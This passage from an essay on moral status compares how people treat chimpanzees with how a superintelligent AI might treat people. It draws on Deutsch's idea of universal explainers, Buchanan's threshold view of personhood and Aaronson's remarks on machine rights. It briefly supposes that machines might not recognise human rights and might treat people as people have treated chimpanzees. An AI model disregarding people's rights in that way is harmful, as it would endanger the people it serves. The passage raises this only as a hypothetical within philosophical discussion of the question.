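People give chimpanzees fewer rights than they give one another, partly because of what chimpanzees can't understand. On Deutsch's view, no mind could outrank people in this way, because every universal explainer, human or machine, is a person, and none can understand something that another never could. The philosopher Allen Buchanan reached a similar conclusion in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) without assuming that all persons can understand the same things. He argued that personhood is a threshold. Once a being can respond to reasons and answer for its actions, it has full moral standing, and being better at these things doesn't give it more. A brilliant judge has no more human rights than the people in her court. A superintelligent machine could also be above this threshold, and Aaronson wrote in 2008 that people would have to recognise the rights of machines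 that demanded them with originality, humour and wit. Machines might not recognise people's rights in return, but Aaronson's *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* describes one possible future in which people need never worry that AI will treat them as they have treated chimpanzees, either because systems trained by current methods don't tend to behave that way or because researchers have learned how to prevent it.
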